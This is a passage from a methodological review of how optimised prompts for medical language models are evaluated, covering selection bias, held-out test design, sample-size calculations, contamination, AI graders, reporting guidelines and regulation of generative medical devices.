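In *clickBrick prompt engineering*, Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026) had models read psychiatric admission notes and record whether each of 12 kinds of symptom was present. People built the prompts by adding parts one at a time, such as a professional role, a definition, labelled examples or a request to reason. Three raters had labelled the notes of 100 patients. The researchers used the same 100 cases to choose the best prompt for each symptom and to measure the accuracy they reported for it.

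For Llama 3.1 70B, balanced accuracy averaged 82.8% with the best prompts and 56.2% with the worst, a difference of 26.5 points. But some prompts contained deliberate typing errors, and these performed worst for five of the 12 symptoms. The more useful comparison is with the basic question that each series of prompts started from, which averaged 76.4%, making the gain 6.3 points.

Some of those 6.3 points are probably luck. If four to ten equally good prompts disagreed on 10% of the cases, the top score on 100 cases would be about 2 to 3 points too high. The published interval for the best prompts, 81.2% to 84.4%, doesn't account for this because it assumes Verhees and colleagues picked those prompts in advance. The largest improvement, 23.4 points for sleep problems, is too big for luck of this kind to explain.

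A second experiment provides some independent support. Verhees and colleagues used the best and worst prompts to extract symptoms from 2,520 cases, then used those symptoms to predict each patient's diagnosis at discharge. Balanced accuracy was 76.2% with Llama's best prompts and 71.9% with its worst. This is a fairer test because the discharge diagnoses were not used to choose the prompts, but it again leaves out the basic question.

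The paper warns that automated search could overfit to the labelled cases and calls for "rigorous external validation". People who rank their own prompts on 100 cases could also overfit to those cases.

### Prompts frozen before the test

Madl and Cook-Greuter (2026) took far more care over this in *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions*. They studied a psychological test in which people complete sentences such as "I am..." and trained scorers use the answers to place them at one of several stages of adult development.

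Madl and Cook-Greuter used an evolutionary search to write scoring instructions for a 72-billion-parameter model, keeping the instructions that best predicted the stages of 43,933 completed sentences. They then froze the instructions and tested the system on 851 people whose answers the search had never used. The system agreed exactly with the expert in 86.1% of cases (95% interval 83.8% to 88.4%). This test was not entirely independent, because the small statistical model that turns 75 separate scores into a stage was trained on the same 851 people, using cross-validation.

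The last test had no such overlap. A separately trained person scored 47 more people without seeing the system's results and agreed with the system on 40 of them (85.1%). The Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 93%, which is consistent with the larger test but too wide to confirm its result closely.

Madl and Cook-Greuter also checked for data leakage and found that 1.2% of the completed sentences matched examples in the scoring manual, which had been part of the model's training. The model scored people with at least one matching sentence no more accurately than the rest. They add that separate data sets can't rule out every problem, since both contain the same kind of text from partly similar people.

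It is less clear how much the optimised instructions contributed. The same model reached 59.2% when it judged the stage directly, but the full system added both the statistical model and the optimised instructions.

### Medprompt on clinical decisions

A prompting method that works on exams can fail on other medical tasks. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested Medprompt on 36 teaching cases with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested a version that used random examples instead of similar ones.

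Medprompt helped the models choose diagnostic tests, raising Gemini's score from 46.5% to 71.5% and GPT-4o's from 24.8% to 36.9%. But scores for listing possible diagnoses fell from 62.3% to 47.6% for Gemini and from 68.6% to 59.2% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score for treatment also fell, from 71.0% to 50.2%.

These changes are hard to interpret, partly because the test sets were small. After Chai and Zomorrodi set aside about 30% of the cases as examples, roughly 15 remained for diagnostic tests and 22 for treatment. They also preferred examples that the model had already solved by reasoning step by step, which left a disproportionate number of cases where such reasoning had failed in the test sets. This probably put Medprompt at a disadvantage, because it relies on step-by-step reasoning.

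The scoring is a bigger problem. A model could select several options, and its score was the share of correct options it had selected, with no penalty for wrong ones, so selecting every option would have scored 100%. Medprompt may therefore have changed how many options the models selected more than how well they chose.

### What each study used to choose and to test

The table puts the designs side by side. Intervals marked "rough" come from the published percentages and the standard error formula.

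| Study | Task and models | Labelled cases that chose the prompt | Final test | Gain and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues | Medical questions; GPT-4 | Design by hand on 80% of each set | The other 20% | 91.3% on kept-back questions, 90.6% on the rest |
| Maharjan and colleagues | MedQA; Yi 34B | Design by hand | MedQA | 14.2 points (rough interval 10 to 18) |
| Myles and colleagues | Errors in notes; GPT-5 and six Qwen3 models | 574 exam-style notes | 597 exam-style and 328 hospital notes | GPT-5: 9.5 points (rough interval 5 to 14) and 15.2 (8 to 22) |
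| Singhvi and colleagues | Five imaging tasks; ten models | 500 per search, including those used for writing | 104 to 1,586 examples | SIMBA: 3 to 42 points on average; intervals often very wide |
| Bogireddy and colleagues | Answers from hospital notes; GPT-4.1 | 20 cases | 100 hidden cases | 9.6 points over two examples, including a vote; no interval |
| McCoy and colleagues | Consultation templates; six models | 20 templates | 125 templates | No comparison with a starting prompt |
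| Aali and colleagues | Four medical sets; six models | 62 or 100 questions | 308 to 1,000 questions | MIPROv2: about 5 points, nearly all from step-by-step reasoning; each score within about 2 to 5 points |
| Verhees and colleagues | Psychiatric symptoms; two models | 100 cases | The same 100 cases | Llama: 6.3 points over the basic question; interval ignores selection |
| Madl and Cook-Greuter | Stages of adult development; one 72B model | 43,933 sentences | 851 people, then 47 | Agreement of 86.1% (83.8 to 88.4) and 85.1% |
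| Chai and Zomorrodi | Clinical decisions; three models | No search; about 30% of cases served as examples | About 8 to 25 cases per task | From a loss of 21 points to a gain of 25; no intervals |

Every study here that ran an automated search kept separate cases for the final test. Ten studies are too few to show how common this is in medicine, and Verhees and colleagues write that papers rarely report in detail how researchers made their design choices.

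Even when a paper reports its design, the names of its data sets can be misleading. In *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale*, the researchers repeatedly revised their prompt on an "initial test set" of 100 patients, which made it a selection set. In *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports*, a study of cancer staging, the "validation" set served as a test set because it stayed hidden until the final evaluation. MIPROv2 chose the prompts using half of the original training data.

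A correctly separated test set can also be too small to give a precise score. *Evidence-domain translation in the Lyme disease controversy over persistent post-treatment symptoms* used GEPA to sort research papers, with 54 records for training, 18 for selection and 19 held out. A single record changes the held-out score by about 5 percentage points. The paper states that these records were not meant to estimate accuracy on the whole literature, and that they may be easier than average because they included only records on which the earlier labels agreed exactly.

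## Held-out evaluation in clinical settings

A hospital that wants to use an optimised prompt needs to test it on cases that were not used in the search and that resemble those of its own patients. It also needs enough cases to detect a worthwhile difference. Whether the test is sound depends mostly on how it is designed, before anyone scores an answer.

### What to fix before the test

Researchers should first record everything that can change a score: the full prompt, the exact model version, the decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum response length), and the rule for marking responses right or wrong. The marking rule is easy to overlook. If someone improves the script that reads answers after looking at test responses, they have fitted part of the system to the test, even if the prompt stayed the same.

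*A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) separates what an optimiser may change from what must stay fixed. In its example, a program decides which research papers belong in a systematic review. The review's inclusion criteria and the required form of the answer stay fixed, and GEPA may rewrite only the instructions around them. The same division would suit a program that sorts patients by urgency, because an optimiser allowed to rewrite the definition of "urgent" could raise its score by making the task easier.

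Susnjak also saves the chosen prompt together with the criteria, scoring function, settings, software versions and individual predictions, so that someone else can rerun the test. He sets the answering model's temperature to 0 and the rewriting model's to about 1, because a search benefits from varied suggestions. The right temperature for a clinical test is the one the clinic will use.

The researchers should also name their main comparison and the result they would consider good enough. Fang and colleagues advise basing that target on how people will use the answers and how well human experts agree with one another. If two specialists agree on only 80% of cases, a target of 95% agreement with one of them makes little sense. The optimised prompt should be compared with a strong simple prompt as well as the plain one, since an instruction to reason step by step accounted for nearly all of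 MIPROv2's average gain on four medical question sets.

### Splitting by patient, period or hospital

Splitting records at random works badly for hospital data. A patient admitted three times leaves three sets of notes with the same diagnoses, many of the same drugs and often whole paragraphs copied from one admission to the next. If the first set is used to write the prompt and the third is in the test, the test partly measures memorisation. GEPA's standard instructions are to include niche facts from the training examples, so such details could well end up in a prompt.

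The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their approaches, sets out ten short principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Under the fourth, training and test data should be independent, and developers should consider every likely source of dependence, including patients, sites and how the data were acquired.

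Keeping all of a patient's records on one side of the split shows how the prompt handles new patients at the same hospital. Choosing the prompt on records up to June and testing it on records from July onwards is closer to real use, because drugs, guidelines and note templates change. A test at another hospital is harder still, since abbreviations and laboratory units may differ. Related exam questions should also stay on one side of the split, because several may share one patient description and question banks contain reworded copies.

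Related records also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. If each patient contributes $m$ questions, and the results for one patient's questions have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 1,250 questions from 250 patients, five each, and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 570. A confidence interval that treats all 1,250 as independent would be about a third too narrow.

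### Opening the test set once

The researchers then run the starting prompt and the chosen prompt on the same test questions and report the result, whatever it is. If they revise the prompt afterwards, they need new questions to test the next version. If they find a real fault, such as a script that misreads one answer format, they should fix it and publish the scores from before and after the fix.

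The main result should be the paired difference with its interval. With $n$ questions, and $b$ and $c$ counted as for McNemar's test, the gain and its standard error are

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

Suppose that, out of 1,250 questions, the new prompt gets 78 right that the old one gets wrong, and the old one gets 47 right that the new one gets wrong. The new prompt's accuracy is then 2.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.2 points. A paper can report the two counts, $b = 78$ and $c = 47$, alongside the gain in one line.

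Researchers should have the model answer every question k times with each prompt, fixing k in advance, so that they can report both average accuracy and all-of-k accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in all k runs. They also have to repeat the whole prompt search to learn how much the method's results vary. They can test every resulting prompt on the same held-out questions, provided they report all the results or have already chosen one prompt by its selection score.

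A paper can also report, with no extra work, how many candidates the program scored and the winner's score on the selection set. Together with the starting prompt's score on the same set, these numbers let readers see how much choosing the best result inflated the apparent improvement.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The sample size for a paired comparison depends on two quantities: the smallest gain worth detecting, $\delta$, and the share of questions, $d$, that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate requirement is

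$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gain, called power. If the prompts' results differ on 10% of questions, detecting a gain of 2.5 points requires $7.84 \times 0.10 / 0.025^2 \approx 1{,}250$ questions.

| Questions on which one prompt is right and the other wrong | Needed to detect a 2.5-point gain | Needed to detect a 5-point gain |
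|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,250 | about 300 |
| 20% | about 2,500 | about 630 |
| 30% | about 3,800 | about 940 |

MedQA's 1,273 test questions are therefore just enough to detect a gain of 2.5 points if the two prompts rarely disagree, but far too few if they disagree as often as MedGemma's direct and step-by-step answers did. Researchers can estimate the disagreement rate $d$ on the selection questions before choosing the test size.

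With 50 questions and 10% disagreement, the prompts differ on only about five questions. Even if the new prompt won all five, the result would miss the usual 5% significance threshold, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time. The 64-question audit described earlier is also too small to detect a gain of a few points.

Ruling out rare, serious errors takes many test cases. Suppose doctors review 300 responses and find no dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The true rate could therefore still be nearly 1 in 100, or about two dangerous answers a day at a clinic that asks 200 questions daily. Dividing three by the number of cases approximates this upper limit, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. Running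 the same 300 cases ten times doesn't count as 3,000, because the set may not include the cases that would cause serious errors.

Few hospitals can pay doctors to read 3,000 responses for every prompt. They can instead write test cases that are likely to produce errors, such as a pregnant patient asking about a drug that harms the fetus. This finds dangerous errors more quickly but can't show how often they would occur in practice.

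### Exam questions that the model has already seen

Even if the test questions are kept out of the prompt search, the model may have seen them and their answers during its original training. MedQA, for example, has been public since 2020, years before Llama 3 was released.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, discuss the same problem for licensing exams in that field. Many past questions are online, and outsiders could not obtain the complete training data for the models in the reviewed studies to check for overlap. Part of a high score may therefore come from remembered questions, but the reviewers can't tell how much.

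Both prompts use the same model, so memorised answers tend to raise both scores. The measured gain from one prompt to the other may be accurate even when both scores are much too high. Memorised answers can also hide a gain, because no prompt can improve on a question that the model already answers correctly from memory.

The best way to keep test cases out of a model's training data is to write them after its training has ended and keep them off the internet. Zhou, Wang and colleagues recommend regular tests with newly collected clinical cases. Such cases are expensive, so a hospital may want to reuse them. It should first check the terms of the service, because the company may train its next model on whatever users send it.

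### Wrong answer keys and generous graders

New questions from the same source usually have the same kinds of mistakes in their answer key. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise to the comparison. Consistent ones are worse, because an optimiser can learn to reproduce them and so raise its held-out score. Hospital records are an especially difficult source of correct answers because, as IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) points out, the treatment a doctor chose may reflect what the patient could afford or preferred. A model that recommended something else might not be wrong.

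Checking a whole answer key takes a lot of expert time, but a comparison of two prompts depends only on the questions where their answers differ. In the example above, experts could recheck the 125 questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong, plus any where both were marked wrong for different answers. They should not know which prompt gave which answer. This would correct most of the error in the gain, though not in either prompt's overall accuracy.

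Free-text answers have no answer key, so researchers often use a second language model to grade them. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared such graders with medical experts on 500 difficult questions. The experts' average scores for the reasoning of twelve models ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. A grading model without a reference gave average scores from 0.82 to 0.91, and its ranking of the models barely correlated with the experts' (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order).

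How well the grader ranks answers matters more here than how generously it scores them, because an optimiser has to pick the best of several candidates. A grader with a rank correlation near zero would give it little help, on old questions or new ones. When Zhou, Xie and colleagues also gave the grader reasoning steps written by experts, the correlation rose to 0.88. Grading took less than an hour with a small commercial model, compared with about 62 hours for the experts, although experts still had to write the reference steps first.

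Scores still depended on the choice of grader even with those steps. Larger models scored one set of responses at about 0.52 to 0.55, while three small Llama models scored the same responses at 0.70 to 0.89. Evaluators who use an AI grader should therefore fix its version and prompt in advance, and have doctors grade a random sample of the test responses.

### Sample splitting when a model fills in the results

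Some studies go beyond scoring answers and estimate what would have happened to patients. For example, a program might recommend a treatment for each patient in a hospital's records, and its developers might want to know how many more patients would have recovered if they had received it. The records show only what happened under the treatment each patient actually received, so developers often use a statistical model to predict the missing outcomes.

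Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the winner's curse can then survive a clean split. Write $\hat{Q}(x,t)$ for the predicted result of treatment $t$ in patient $x$, and split it into the true expected result and an error:

$$\hat{Q}(x,t) = Q^*(x,t) + R(x,t).$$

A program that picks the treatment with the best predicted result will tend to pick treatments whose results it overestimates, those for which $R$ is positive. If the errors are random noise, a second model fitted to separate records will have different errors, and its estimates for the chosen treatments won't be exaggerated. But the errors may instead come from the form of the model, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is wrong in the same places however many records are used. A second model of the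 same form will then have the same errors as the first, so its estimates will seem to support the same choices.

The paper's simplest example can be read as a drug dose. The benefit rises steadily until the dose reaches 99% of the maximum, then falls to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits nearly all the data well, with a typical error of about 6% of the greatest possible benefit. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit leads to the maximum dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the greatest possible benefit and the true benefit is zero. The data are unlimited and past doses were assigned at random, so neither more patients nor another split of the data would help.

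That example is extreme by design, but the same thing happened in a more realistic simulation. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no method could produce higher employment than random assignment. The usual evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. They also examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions. Of these, 53 relied on predicted results, including 16 about healthcare.

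Researchers can measure accuracy on exam questions without predicting missing results, because they can run any prompt on any question and compare the answer with the key. They do have to predict missing results when a paper claims that a prompt would have prevented a certain number of wrong treatments or deaths. I think AI graders raise a similar problem, because their scores are also a model's estimates, and their errors persist on new questions.

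If past treatments were assigned at random with known probabilities, researchers can instead validly evaluate the program using only patients who happened to receive the treatment it recommends, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. This uses real results, but from fewer patients, so the intervals are wider. A randomised trial of the program itself would avoid the difficulty.

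### Different patients and updated models

A held-out score measures performance on the kinds of cases in the held-out set. Suppose a prompt for finding errors in medical notes catches 80% of the faulty notes and wrongly flags 20% of the correct ones. If half the notes are faulty, as in many research collections, 80% of its alerts are right. With the same prompt and model on a ward where 5% of notes are faulty, only 17% of alerts are right. Doctors who find that five alerts in six are false will probably start to ignore them.

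Companies that host models may also update them without notice, and Fang and colleagues warn that researchers can find it difficult to get an older version back. These updates are a particular risk for optimised prompts. Marchenko and Somov found that some of their prompts for Gemma lowered accuracy on two other models. An update within one model family is a smaller change than a switch to another model, but the gain from optimisation may still not survive it.

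A hospital should use a fixed model version if the company offers one, and keep a private set of cases for retesting. After any update, it should run both the optimised prompt and the plain one on these cases, because the plain prompt may now be better. The hospital can reuse the same cases after each update as long as nobody adjusts the prompt in response to the scores.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

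The most detailed checklist for published studies is TRIPOD-LLM, which Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Several concern prompt optimisation directly:

| Subitem | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| 5c | Dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and in evaluation |
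| 6a | The model's name, version and last date of training |
| 6c | How the model generated text, including prompt engineering, temperature and other settings |
| 7c | How the researchers calculated the results, and the date they ran any closed model |
| 9a | How they designed and selected the prompts |
| 9b | Which data they used to develop the prompts |

Comparing the dates reported under 5c and 6a shows whether the test questions are newer than the model. Subitem 9b would show whether a study chose and tested its prompt on the same cases. But no item explicitly requires the number of candidate prompts or the score the winning prompt received during selection, so a paper could satisfy the checklist without giving readers enough information to calculate the overstatement. The items on study protocols and registration apply only to evaluations in healthcare settings, so they don't cover exam-question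 studies like AutoMedPrompt.

A checklist also helps only if researchers follow it. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a 2025 systematic review, applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often omitted prompting details and seldom shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 review of radiology, also judged reporting to be insufficient.

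Regulators focus mainly on the finished product. IMDRF's 2025 principles call for independent test data, reference answers suited to the device's purpose, tests of the clinician and the device working together, and monitoring after release, but they give no sample sizes. IMDRF's technical framework, published as a draft in April 2026, also advises manufacturers who build devices around another company's language model to check the model's version history, how often it changes and how long the supplier will support it. It lists worse performance after a supplier's update as a risk to manage. It also repeats a warning that "validation" means tuning to many programmers but final proof to device regulators. The draft describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance.

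The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) loosened some requirements in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin. IMDRF's April draft still relies on the forum's 2017 document of the same title.

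In August the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. In a passage quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the agency says a generative device may have so many possible inputs and outputs that the usual testing on a representative sample is impractical.

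The paper therefore considers an approach loosely modelled on the training of doctors. According to the law firm Katten's summary, a device would first pass benchmark tests and then show that it is competent in clinical conditions. The second stage could range from a limited study of past records to a shadow deployment, according to Digital Health Insights, and the device might have to repeat the benchmarks periodically after release. If manufacturers tuned their prompts between attempts, the winner's curse could inflate their scores, so the questions would have to stay secret or keep changing.

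Crowell & Moring note that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can reveal common faults quickly but is much less effective at finding rare ones. Someone has to review thousands of responses to find an error that occurs once in a thousand, and by then patients have received the advice. These plans have little to apply to yet. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

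### From the model's accuracy to the user's

IMDRF's draft separates external validation, which tests the model on new data, from clinical evaluation, which tests the whole device with its users. A silent study is one step between them. It runs the system on real patients as they arrive but hides the output from clinicians, so the output can't affect care. This tests the prompt on current cases, with their missing and badly worded information, but can't show what clinicians would do with the answers. They might trust a wrong answer or ignore a right one, and the draft lists both as risks.

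In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use.

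| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models could evidently name the conditions, but much of that knowledge was lost in the conversation. A patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or fail to pick the right suggestion from several. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, and found that neither these simulations nor standard medical benchmarks predicted how badly real people would do.

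This study didn't test optimised prompts, and doctors would probably use a chatbot differently from the public. But it shows that a gain of 2.5 points on complete, well-written exam questions may matter little to someone typing a few words about a headache. A better target for an optimiser might be a prompt that makes the model ask for missing symptoms. That ability wouldn't raise scores on MedQA, because its questions already include the symptoms.

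To test an optimised prompt on the public, researchers would have to randomise people between the old prompt and the new one. The comparison would lose the advantage of pairing, because people who had worked through a case with one prompt would remember it when using the other. Detecting a rise from 35% to 45% in correctly named conditions would take about 375 people in each group, with one case per person. Recruiting that many people is feasible for one final prompt, but hardly for every candidate in a search.
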